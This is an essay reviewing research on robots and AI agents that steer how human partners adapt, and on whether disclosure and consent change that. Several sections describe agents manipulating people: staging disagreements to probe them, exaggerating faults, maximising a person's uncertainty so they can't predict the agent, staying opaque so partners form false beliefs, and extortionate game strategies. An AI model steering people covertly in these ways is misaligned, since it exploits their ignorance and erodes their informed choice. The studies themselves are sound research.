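# Disclosure and consent when AI agents steer how their human partners adapt

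## How an AI partner steers what people learn

People who work alongside a machine adapt to it. A driver learns how strongly the brakes respond, and a warehouse worker learns where the robot cart tends to stop. Most machines have no model of this process, but some robots and software agents predict how their partner, the human who works with them, will adapt, and choose actions that push the adaptation in a particular direction. An agent steers its partner when it chooses its actions or words partly because of how they will change what the partner learns or does later.

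A robot with better information than its human partner may get the job done better by steering the person toward its approach, and the person may be glad of it afterwards. But the robot is also shaping the person's habits, often without telling them. Whether telling them would make this acceptable, and whether the steering would still work if they knew, depends largely on the details of the method.

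### Two ways to turn a table

The standard example, from robotics, is *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), which studied a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room together. They can turn the table so that HERB faces the door or faces away from it, but it moves only when both turn it in the same direction. Facing the door is better for the team because HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the doorway only in that position. An inexperienced partner doesn't know about the sensor and may well start turning the table the other way.

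When a robot and a person carry a table together, the robot can get its way by always insisting, because the job cannot finish otherwise, but the person may stop trusting or using it. If the robot always gives way, it avoids conflict, but they carry the table badly. The robot should instead insist with flexible people and yield to stubborn ones, which requires a way to tell them apart.

The robot, HERB, steers the person using the bounded-memory adaptation model from *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, an earlier conference paper by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues. In the model, the person follows one of a few "modes", here clockwise or counterclockwise. When the person's mode differs from the robot's, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. "Bounded memory" means that people are assumed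 to react only to the last few steps. The researchers chose three steps after a pilot with a memory of one step, in which HERB and the person sometimes kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other on a narrow street.

A person with α = 0.4 has a 0.6 chance of still holding out after one disagreement, 0.36 after two and 0.216 after three. So after three disagreements, about 78% of such people have come round (1 − 0.6³), compared with only 27% of people with α = 0.1.

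HERB estimates α from what the person does. It starts with equal weight on five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Holding out in a disagreement has probability 1 − α, so if the person holds out the first time, the five weights change from 20% each to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0% (ignoring a small allowance for random behavior). The average estimate of α then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person had switched at the first disagreement instead, the estimate would have risen to 0.75.

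Whether HERB should keep insisting then depends on how much better the better turn is and how much value is lost to delay. As an invented example, if the worse turn is worth 0.8 of the better one and each stalled step takes 5% off the value of whatever follows, insisting until the person switches is worth 0.95α / (1 − 0.95(1 − α)). For α = 0.4 that is 0.88, more than the 0.8 from yielding, so HERB should insist. For α = 0.1 it is 0.66, so HERB should yield. The break-even point is around α = 0.21.

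HERB's planner solves a harder version of this problem because it has to act before it has a reliable estimate of α. Disagreeing with the person early on helps it estimate α, apart from any effect on how the table is turned. In the experiments, HERB always began by turning the table its own way and gave in only once it had strong evidence that the person would not. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that in a longer task, the robot might run its tests where they do little harm to the task, and might disagree with a person who is already doing the right thing to see how they react.

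The main experiment collected usable data from 69 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table. The researchers set the starting angle so that the worse turn looked closer, and they excluded anyone who already preferred HERB's way. With the steering robot, 57% of participants ended up turning HERB's way, compared with 26% with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also rated the steering robot as more trustworthy than a third robot that never gave way. When asked about the experience, some said HERB "was programmed to move this way", others supposed it could not move backwards, and some guessed correctly that it was trying to face the door.

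A second experiment tested how long the effect lasts by giving 43 people four trials and erasing HERB's estimate of α halfway through. Everyone who had switched in the first half stayed switched. Only 13% of those who had held out switched in the second half, even though they trusted HERB more by then. In a further experiment, people went from the table to a hallway where they had to get past HERB, and 79% of those who had held out at the table held out again. Several explained that they expected HERB to give way again because it had done so before. They had been learning about HERB while it was learning about them, which a model with a fixed α doesn't account for.

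Later work kept the basic design. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added spoken commands, which people obey with a separate probability. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), a robot carrying an object with a person leads until a running measure of the person's "stubbornness" passes a threshold, and then the robot follows.

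### Steering a person's picture of the world

Treating learning as a switch between two modes oversimplifies it, because people often change their behavior as their understanding changes, which tends to happen gradually. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues) moved toward a more gradual account with a model in which people start out wrong about what the robot can do and partly adjust as they see the results of their own and the robot's actions. An overview of this work, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), points out that a robot planning with such a model may even fail on purpose so that the person learns from the failure. It describes the team as "underactuated", an engineering term for a machine with more moving parts than motors, because the robot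 can influence the person only through its own actions.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, gave the idea a much more general form. The person has an internal model, a set of numbers θ that stands for whatever they are still learning about: how sluggishly a robot arm responds, say, or which of several goals is worth pursuing. The person acts more or less sensibly on their current θ, and θ changes with experience:

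θ at the next step = f(initial θ, everything the person has seen and done so far)

Nobody knows the true f for human beings, so Tian and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it, using recordings of people getting used to a task. They then include θ in the state of the robot's planning problem, along with the positions of the arm and the objects. As a result, the robot's search for the actions with the highest total reward accounts for what each action will teach the person. When the purpose is teaching, the reward penalizes both the squared distance between the person's θ and the truth and the squared size of the robot's own intervention. These penalties favor correcting the person's θ quickly and then not intervening further.

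This model assumes that the person plans as though the robot were applying no force. Tian and colleagues say that this suits cases where people are doing the task by themselves or do not realize how the robot is guiding them. The assumption matters for disclosure because a partner who has been told about the guidance may well respond differently, and then the trained f would be the wrong one.

An AI agent can also steer people without being designed to. In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object into one of three trays and had not noticed that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with little effort, and an engineer reading the reward function would find no goal of changing what the person wanted. The robot still pushed harder at the beginning, because a person who has come to prefer the right tray needs less help afterwards.

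In the test with people, participants steered a seven-jointed robot arm around a diamond of four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam. The software gave the arm a hidden bias that made it respond wrongly along one direction. Twelve people supplied the data for the learning model and ten others took part in the test, all with technical backgrounds. Each of the ten worked with a teaching robot and a passive one, on different biases and in varying order, for three runs of about a minute each. The teaching robot blended its commands equally with the person's. It began by exaggerating the bias, which pulled the arm further off course and made the fault easy to notice.

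By the available measure, the teaching worked. The researchers could not measure θ directly, so they compared each person's commands with the best possible commands for that arm, and these were significantly closer with the teaching robot (p = 0.001). The teaching robot was still blending in its half of the commands throughout, so the result doesn't show how people would do without its guidance. Participants' behavior had shifted in a direction the robot had planned for, but their ratings of their own performance, and of how well they understood the arm, were about the same with both robots. Tian and colleagues suspect that the runs were too short for people to feel a change.

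### What counts as influence

Any robot changes the behavior of people nearby, if only because they walk around it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, offer a definition that filters out most of this. Start with a robot following some initial policy and a person following their baseline policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

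- the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy;
- the person, when dealing with the new policy, follows a policy different from their baseline.

One example is a self-driving car whose designers reward it for keeping a human driver's speed down. The car merges in front of the driver, and the driver slows. In driving studies from the same research, this effect wore off over repeated encounters.

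The definition requires a comparison, and for steering the natural choice is the baseline agent, the agent people would have if the steering were switched off. In the table experiment, the closest match is the robot that learned people's preferences. With that robot, 26% of people changed direction, compared with 57% with the steering robot, so a fair estimate of the steering's effect is 31 percentage points. This baseline is not quite neutral, because that robot also turned its own way in the first round.

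The two conditions don't depend on the person's interests or on what the person knows. The car that slows a driver down and the arm that teaches an operator both meet the conditions. So does the HERB that never gives way, which gets more reward and changes people's behavior without modeling them. Steering is narrower, since the agent must act partly because of the effect it predicts on its partner.

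Agents can learn to steer their partners during training, without anyone specifying an α. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game used to test teamwork, in which two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. The researchers first trained a set of simulated cooks to adapt to partners with fixed habits, and these cooks learned to wait and see what the other would make. They then trained a new agent with these cooks, and it learned to choose first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and when it did, the partner adopted that recipe 84% of the time.

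In a study with 25 people, this agent and its human partner delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest rival agent. The players also rated it as much more adaptive than the rival. The figures on leading come from simulated partners, so the agent may not have led the humans in the same way. If it did, the players felt that the agent was adapting to them while it was leading them.

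Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, directly reward an agent for steering its partners. During training, the agent receives a bonus whenever the team's recent play comes to resemble that of stronger teams in a reference collection. In a test with 30 people, in teams of two humans and one agent, it outperformed the agents they compared it with. Such systems are still uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found people and machines adapting to each other in only seven.

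### Thirty sessions with the same robot

The longest run of the table task was four trials. Suppose one person and HERB carry tables together for thirty sessions. The person has α = 0.4 and starts out turning the wrong way. In the first session, HERB holds its direction for up to three disagreements, which gives a 78% chance that the person switches. If the person doesn't switch, HERB yields and tries again next session. Once the person has switched, the repeated trials suggest that they will stay switched. HERB keeps its estimate of α between sessions and refines it by occasionally disagreeing in open rooms, where a stalled table does little harm, so that it can predict how the person will respond in a narrow doorway. By session thirty, the person turns the table HERB's way without thinking about it. Perhaps they do the same with human colleagues, even though HERB's reason for turning that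 way, to point its sensor at the door, doesn't apply to them.

Identity disclosure means telling the partner that they are dealing with an AI. It adds nothing with HERB, which is plainly a robot, but it matters when the partner is a voice or a line of text. Intent disclosure means telling the partner that the agent is trying to change their behavior or views, and in which direction. Here, the person would learn that HERB will try to get them to turn the table so that it faces the door. Method disclosure means telling the partner how the steering works. The person would learn that HERB holds out, keeps a running estimate of how readily they give in, and uses some of the disagreements as tests. Explaining about the sensor is different from these disclosures because it gives the person a reason to turn the table HERB's way without necessarily revealing that HERB is steering them.

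A human partner consents by giving permission, which changes what another may do. For example, taking someone's car is borrowing rather than theft if the owner has agreed to it. Knowledge alone does not give permission. A person who knows all about HERB's methods, and who picks up the other end of the table because the shift has started, has not obviously given HERB permission for anything.

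## Why some steering survives being known and some does not

The teaching robot that Tian and colleagues built relies on the person planning as if it weren't helping. As an invented example, suppose the arm's fault drags it 2 centimeters off course every second and the teaching robot adds another 2. A person who knows nothing about the teaching blames the arm for all 4 centimeters, and the bigger error changes their idea of the arm faster. A person who knows that the robot is adding something, but not how much, could put the fault anywhere from 0 to 4 centimeters. A person who knows the exact amount can subtract it, which makes the exaggeration pointless, and the robot could just as well have told them about the fault.

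### What telling does to α

We can use the table-carrying robot HERB to put numbers on the effect of disclosure. HERB's model treats α, the probability that a partner switches after a disagreement, as a fixed trait that the robot has to discover. But a person who finds out what HERB is doing may become more or less willing to switch. The table shows what happens when a partner's α starts at 0.4 and then rises or falls, using the same invented payoffs as before.

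| Partner | α | Chance of switching within three disagreements | Value of insisting | HERB's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told, and resents it | 0.2 | 49% | 0.79 | Yield, narrowly |
| Not told | 0.4 | 78% | 0.88 | Insist |
| Told, and sees the point | 0.7 | 97% | 0.93 | Insist |

The values 0.2 and 0.7 are guesses, so the table shows how much could depend on the partner's reaction, but not which reaction is more likely. Still, a fairly ordinary amount of resentment is enough to make HERB's plan not worth pursuing.

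Method disclosure also teaches the partner how to handle HERB. Two refusals push HERB's estimate of α below the break-even point. So a partner who is happy to turn the table either way, but slightly prefers their own, can refuse twice and expect HERB to give in. HERB would wrongly class this partner as stubborn when they were only using what they had been told. Some people in the hallway experiment worked out a rough version of this strategy without any disclosure.

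A partner has a reason to bluff HERB like this only if their goal differs from HERB's. Someone who just wants the table out of the room, and who believes the explanation about the sensor, gains nothing by bluffing. How much the two sides' interests overlap matters in nearly all of the cases below.

### Steering that works in full view

Economists have a theory of how one person can influence another who knows it is happening. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full result. The judge knows exactly which investigation the prosecutor chose.

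Suppose a judge faces 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminating reports are then about guilty people, so a judge who reads one puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

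Knowing about the design doesn't protect the judge because the judge isn't making a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts one constraint on the prosecutor, which is that the judge's beliefs after the report must average out to the 30% probability of guilt the judge started with. This design meets the constraint because 60% of reports leave the judge at 50% and the other 40% leave the judge certain of innocence. The prosecutor can't raise the average. But at 30% the judge was going to acquit anyway, so the prosecutor loses no convictions by making the judge certain of innocence in 40 of every 100 cases. Lowering the judge's belief in those cases allows the reports in the other 60 to raise it to 50%, which is just enough to convict.

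The prosecutor's investigation does not increase the number of correct verdicts. If the judge acquitted all 100 defendants without it, 70 verdicts would be right. With it, the judge is right about the 40 acquitted and 30 of the 60 convicted, which is also 70. A perfect investigation would have made all 100 verdicts right. Steering can therefore survive complete disclosure and still leave its target no better off than without it.

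Some of the assumptions behind this result matter less than they seem to. One is that the judge convicts when exactly undecided, but the prosecutor could flag 29 innocent people instead of 30, and the judge would then slightly prefer to convict. Another is that the judge treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If convicting an innocent person were twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the judge would need a two-thirds chance of guilt to convict, and the prosecutor could get at most 45 convictions. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate the aversion. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows how many defendants are guilty, and instead considers a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of them.

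Two other assumptions matter more. One is that the judge reasons perfectly. This is standard in the field, and the models that Little (2023) reviews all have an audience that understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Real people do neither reliably, so the theory shows that persuasion can survive being known, but not that it will. The other assumption is commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot distort the result once it is in. A judge who suspected distortion would discount every incriminating report. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real institutions often come close to this kind of commitment. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favors the accused, and leading medical journals consider only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may withhold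 results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor does report.

A robot could steer in this way. Suppose that turning the table HERB's way is better in 30% of rooms, and that the person will go along whenever it is at least 50% likely to be better. HERB could carry a light that comes on in all of those rooms and in three-sevenths of the others. A partner who knew this rule would still have no reason to ignore the light, and would turn the table HERB's way in 60% of rooms. They would need some assurance that the light follows the rule, which is easier to give for fixed software than for a system that keeps learning.

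Commitment to an action can also work when the partner knows about it. If HERB never gives way, its partner must either turn the table its way or stay in the room with it. A partner who knows this from the start will turn the table sooner, so disclosure makes the steering more effective (though people in the table experiment trusted this version of HERB less). The adaptive HERB is in a weaker position because it insists only while its estimate of α stays high enough. Part of its firmness is a bluff, which disclosure exposes. The Overcooked agent that picks a recipe before its partner does is more like the stubborn HERB. Once it has started on a dish, the other cook does best to join in, whether or not they know why the agent moved first.

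### Steering that depends on surprise

When a robot influences people by exploiting a predicted reaction, the influence wears off as they learn what the robot will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this kind of influence with a simulated self-driving car. The car gained reward for slowing a human driver down and lost reward in a collision. The drivers scored points for covering distance and avoiding crashes, so their goals differed from the car's. The car planned its moves as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other makes the best reply. This amounted to assuming that a driver would brake whenever the car merged in front, no matter how many times it had done so before.

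Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten more drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone encountered the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They had first practiced on empty roads until they reached expert-level scores, so that any later change would reflect what they had learned about the car rather than about driving.

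By the last encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the beginning, and the in-person drivers got significantly farther down the road. The online result held for the highway and the intersection but not for the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers had learned to anticipate the merge, and some sped past before the car could complete it.

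The researchers' remedy was to make the robot harder to read. Their most successful version rests on one quantity, b, the probability a person assigns to the robot caring about coordination, for example about avoiding a collision. After each encounter, the person revises b according to how well the robot's behavior fits that idea. The planner then adds a bonus to the robot's ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward + λ × H(b after this encounter)

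H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possibilities it is −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b), which is 1 when b is 0.5, about 0.47 when b is 0.9, and 0.08 when b is 0.99. The robot therefore gets the largest bonus by keeping the person at fifty-fifty, and very little once the person is sure. The number λ sets how much of its task reward the robot will give up for this bonus. Another remedy tested was adding random noise to the robot's movements. In simulations with five kinds of artificial driver, the car with the belief-entropy bonus slowed all five more than the original car or the noisy one did.

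The researchers then tested the entropy bonus on people, using a drone. Eleven participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone flew across their path, 25 times with the ordinary planner and 25 times with the entropy bonus. The ordinary drone always backed off when the person came within a set distance. The drone with the entropy bonus switched at random between a cautious mode, in which it backed off early, and an aggressive mode, in which it backed off only when the person was very close. The ordinary drone spent significantly more time in reverse. It also reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, which suggests that people were learning to push past it, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experiment is good evidence that the unpredictable drone had more influence, but much weaker evidence that the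 predictable one lost influence over time.

These eleven people had seen the drone fly beforehand, but nobody had explained its strategy to them. If they had read, accurately, that it yields sometimes early and sometimes late, at random, they still wouldn't have known what it would do at the next crossing, and much of its influence might have survived. If they had read, also accurately, that it is programmed to avoid hitting them and backs off in both modes, they would have had good reason to keep walking. This second disclosure would have removed the doubt that the entropy bonus rewards the drone for maintaining.

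The same research group's 2025 driving study supports the link between influence and anticipation. Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive alongside three cars, 60 times with each. The first was the original Stackelberg car, and the second was the same car with noise. The third, which they call "Unified", continually models the driver's current strategy and how it shifts in response to the car. All three influenced people at first. By the end, drivers had found ways to avoid the influence of the first two, but the Unified car was still slowing them on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. Drivers rated it significantly harder to predict than either of the others and reported changing their driving more because of it.

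The noisy car failed even though its small random wobbles made its exact path uncertain. A driver who wants to get past needs to know whether the car will let them, and wobbles don't hide that. The survey shows only that the most influential car, the Unified car, was also the least predictable. Its whole method of planning differed from the others', so better timing may also explain some of its influence.

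No participants in these studies were told the robot's strategy; they learned by experience. Disclosure might produce the same anticipation immediately, but it might also be less convincing. A driver who has only been told that a car will swerve away at the last moment may be less willing to risk a crash than one who has seen it swerve ten times. Disclosure could also go further than experience, because it can reveal an aim that watching alone would not make obvious. The driving results make it likely that this kind of steering weakens when people know about it, but they don't show how fast it weakens or how much effect disclosure alone would have.

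They also come from a conflict of interest. The drivers who learned to get past the car did so for their own benefit and to the car's disadvantage. In the table task, where the person and HERB had the same goal, everyone who had switched to HERB's way stayed with it.

### When keeping quiet helps both sides

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, found that robots can hide things even from people whose interests they share. They studied teams in which the person and the robot receive exactly the same reward, so neither has any motive to mislead the other. The person knows the task but doesn't know which of two types of robot they are working with. A "capable" robot can reach any block on a table, while a "confused" one can manage only the near or small ones. They call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about its type whichever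 type it is.

A robot needs time to show what it can do. Suppose, in another invented example, that a team makes 1 unit of progress per step when the person is unsure of the robot's type and 1.2 units when they know it, and that the robot needs k steps of pure demonstration to make its type clear. In a job of T steps, demonstrating gets more done if 1.2(T − k) > T, or T > 6k. The job must therefore be longer than six steps for a quick learner who needs one step of demonstration, and longer than eighteen for a slow learner who needs three. The researchers' simulations show the same pattern. Opaque behavior was the best policy from more starting points when the job was short or the simulated person learned slowly, and transparency became the better policy as jobs got longer.

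Opacity can leave the person with a false belief as well as a gap in their knowledge. In one simulated case, the person starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. Capable and confused robots both head for the nearer, less valuable block, and the person takes this as evidence that the robot is confused. By the end they are certain that it is confused, even when it isn't, although the team has still earned as much as it could expect to.

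The researchers tested the idea on 43 people. Thirty of them shared control of a car online in three-step tasks, and scored significantly higher overall with opaque partners than with transparent ones. The other 13 built towers of blocks with a real robot arm. The team gained points when the person and the arm chose matching blocks and lost points when they didn't. These people also scored higher with the opaque arm. When asked which type of arm they had worked with, they were right 48% of the time for the opaque arm, no better than chance, and 75% of the time for the transparent one. People did not clearly prefer one kind of partner in either study.

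The opaque arm chose the same block whichever type it was, while the transparent arm chose different blocks to signal its type. The opaque arm was therefore probably easier to anticipate, even though it revealed less about itself, and the researchers suggest that this consistency helped people coordinate with it. This makes it almost the reverse of the drone. A note saying "the arm will pick the small block whatever it is capable of" would have done no harm and might have raised the scores.

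The argument for opacity depends on the job being short. If one person carries tables with HERB for thirty sessions, a few minutes of explanation in the first session are a small burden compared with what the team could gain afterwards. A designer who wants to keep HERB's capabilities hidden for all thirty sessions would need another justification.

### Extortion, and the partner who understands it

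In many situations between shared interests and open conflict, both sides gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gain. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model. In the common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperation can be stable when the game repeats indefinitely. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that many arrangements in which one player does better than the other can also be stable in the repeated game.

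In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can impose such an arrangement alone. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes the key fact: a simple strategy that looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. In an extortionate strategy, the relation favors its user. A typical one cooperates 69% of the time after both players cooperated, 54% of the time after it alone defected, and never after the other player defected. In the long run this guarantees

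extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

whatever the other player does. Each point that the other player gains above the 1 they would get from mutual defection brings the extortioner three.

A player who merely adapts tries things out and keeps whatever raises their score. Against an extortioner, cooperating more raises it, so they drift toward cooperating every time. They end up with about 1.9 points per round, better than the 1 from mutual defection, while the extortioner collects about 3.7. The extortioner doesn't deceive them, and needs to know only that they learn, not what their next move will be.

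A player who understands the strategy can see, as the adapting player can't, that if they keep defecting, they give up 0.9 points per round while the extortioner gives up 2.7. This puts them in a strong position to demand a better split. In their abstract, reproduced in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with "a theory of mind about his opponent" can do better, and that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

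But bargaining works only on an opponent who can change. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students played 60 or 500 rounds against a computer that was either extortionate or generous. Half of the students knew their opponent was a computer. In an earlier experiment by another group, generosity had earned more than extortion when players didn't know they faced a program and played 60 rounds. Wang and colleagues got the same result whenever students were unaware. Extortion earned more only when students knew about the computer and played 500 rounds. It then earned 2.94 points per round against 2.26 for generosity, and the students' rate of cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

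So identity disclosure helped the extortioner. The researchers suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine than from other people. Players who knew they faced a fixed program may also have reasoned that punishing it would achieve nothing, so they might as well take the 1.9 points. The students did not learn the strategy itself, so the experiment doesn't test what method disclosure would do. It does suggest that telling people only that they are dealing with an AI can make them easier to steer.

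Unlike the computer in this experiment, HERB responds to resistance. A partner who knows that HERB yields to stubborn people can get their way by holding out. If the designers removed that feature, people couldn't outmaneuver the robot, but it also couldn't adapt to someone who had a good reason to turn the table the other way.

### Would the plan still work if the partner knew it?

Before building anything, a designer can test whether a steering plan would still work if the partner knew about it. The agent's planner already contains a model of the partner. The designer replaces it with a model of someone who has read the plan and responds in their own interest, then recalculates the agent's advantage. If the advantage disappears, it came from the partner's ignorance. Moral philosophers use a similar test to judge whether a policy is legitimate, but here it only predicts whether the steering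 will work. The prosecutor's plan, for example, passes easily even though the judge gains nothing from it.

Whether HERB's steering over the thirty sessions would survive being known depends on the part of the plan. The explanation about the sensor survives because it works only when the partner knows it. Holding out against a partner still works if they care mainly about getting the table through the door, but it fails if they prefer their own way and know that two refusals will get it. The small disagreements that HERB stages as tests in open rooms would probably stop working, because a partner who knows about them can go along with HERB there and hold firm in a narrow doorway, where an accurate estimate of α matters.

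Whether steering survives disclosure may also depend on when the partner learns of it. A partner who hears about the plan in session one can decide how to respond before forming any habits. By session thirty the habit has formed, and the same disclosure might change nothing, even if it would have prevented the habit at the start. The table experiments were too short to test this.

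## Experiments on disclosure in joint tasks with robots and bots

HERB could simply state its aims. In the spoken-command version of the table task, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot under three conditions. In one, it could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". In another, it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", which hints at a reason for the disagreement without telling the person which way to turn. In the third, it could only turn the table.

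The researchers recruited 151 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each person one of these robots. With the silent robot, 60% of participants switched to the better turn, compared with 79% with the robot that claimed to know the best way and 100% with the robot that gave commands. This last rate was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Some people in the command group never heard a command, because they switched after a single silent disagreement. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 50 people. A result of 100% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%, which is still much higher than 60%.

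Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the robot was trustworthy. Ratings of the commanding robot and the silent robot were equivalent to within half a point. The researchers could not show the same equivalence for the robot that claimed to know best, and they conclude that it failed to keep people's trust. This conclusion goes a little beyond the test, since failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower. But participants' comments also suggest lower trust. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another suspected that HERB was programmed to oppose them.

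In a follow-up with 52 people, HERB dropped the "I think" and said that it knew the best way. People still doubted the claim, but 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the 79% who switched when HERB said "I think". The researchers did not test the 90% against the silent robot's 60%. Those two groups took part at different times, but with about fifty people in each, a gap of 30 points would rarely arise by chance. So the bolder claim may have changed what people did even though many of them did not believe it.

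Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people doubted HERB because they had no way to check what it said. They contrast this with earlier research in which the message "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking, improved people's driving. HERB might have done better by saying that its camera could not see the door, but the researchers did not try this.

### Asking is not the same as disclosing a strategy

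A command to turn the table clockwise comes close to intent disclosure, because it tells the person which way the robot is trying to get them to turn, but it doesn't reveal the robot's method. The commanding robot keeps running estimates of α and of the probability that the person will obey a command. It then applies silent pressure, gives a command or gives way, depending on which has the highest expected reward. The participants knew nothing about these estimates.

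The command was both the disclosure and the means of influence. The 100% result shows that asking works, but not whether HERB's silent steering would have worked on people who knew about it. To test that, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same silent robot and explain its strategy to only half of them.

The result is encouraging for designers, though, because an open request got more people to adapt than silent pressure did, without measurably reducing trust. Hiding its aim did not help the silent robot get the table through the door.

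### Telling people that their partner is a bot

In the 2019 paper *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot. About half of each group, chosen at random, were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and the rest were told the opposite. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of people's beliefs about what it was. They did not vary what people knew about the partner's strategy.

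The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. People cooperated more with a bot they took for a human than with a real human, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over the game. Cooperation with a known bot started well below the human level and matched it only after that decline.

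The label made no significant difference in the first round. It did in the second and third rounds, regardless of what the partner had done so far, and the gap lasted through round 50. Playing with a cooperative bot did not close the gap. The researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that players tend to do better if they treat a bot like a human, but these people behaved much like those who had been told only that their partner was a bot.

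Disclosure also changed the bot. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", its expected payoff per round, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when actual payoffs are lower. As it falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. It fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. This complicates any experiment with a learning agent, because people who know more behave differently, the agent adapts to them, and the two groups soon work with slightly different agents.

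These results concern only disclosure of the bot's identity. Nobody was told that the bot was adapting to them, or that it rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Disclosing this method might well have had the opposite effect, since a player who knows that defection will be punished has a good reason to cooperate. The warning gave people the conclusion without that reason, much as HERB did when it claimed to know best. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their finding to disclosure that a bot is not human, and they suggest that later studies try describing the bot's learning abilities.

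They also point out that a bot can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot.

### Does the penalty persist with newer AI?

The evidence on how people behave with partners they know are AI is mixed. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games tested when their partner was an AI rather than a human. Two experiments from 2026 found that this effect can disappear when people and AI agents can talk first.

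Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas with 234 people in two British laboratories. Most played with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and were told so in the instructions. Each person played seven games, and after every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A three-minute chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Among people who chatted before every round, those playing with the AI cooperated about 8 points more than a separate group playing with humans, but this gap was only marginally significant and had faded by the last three games.

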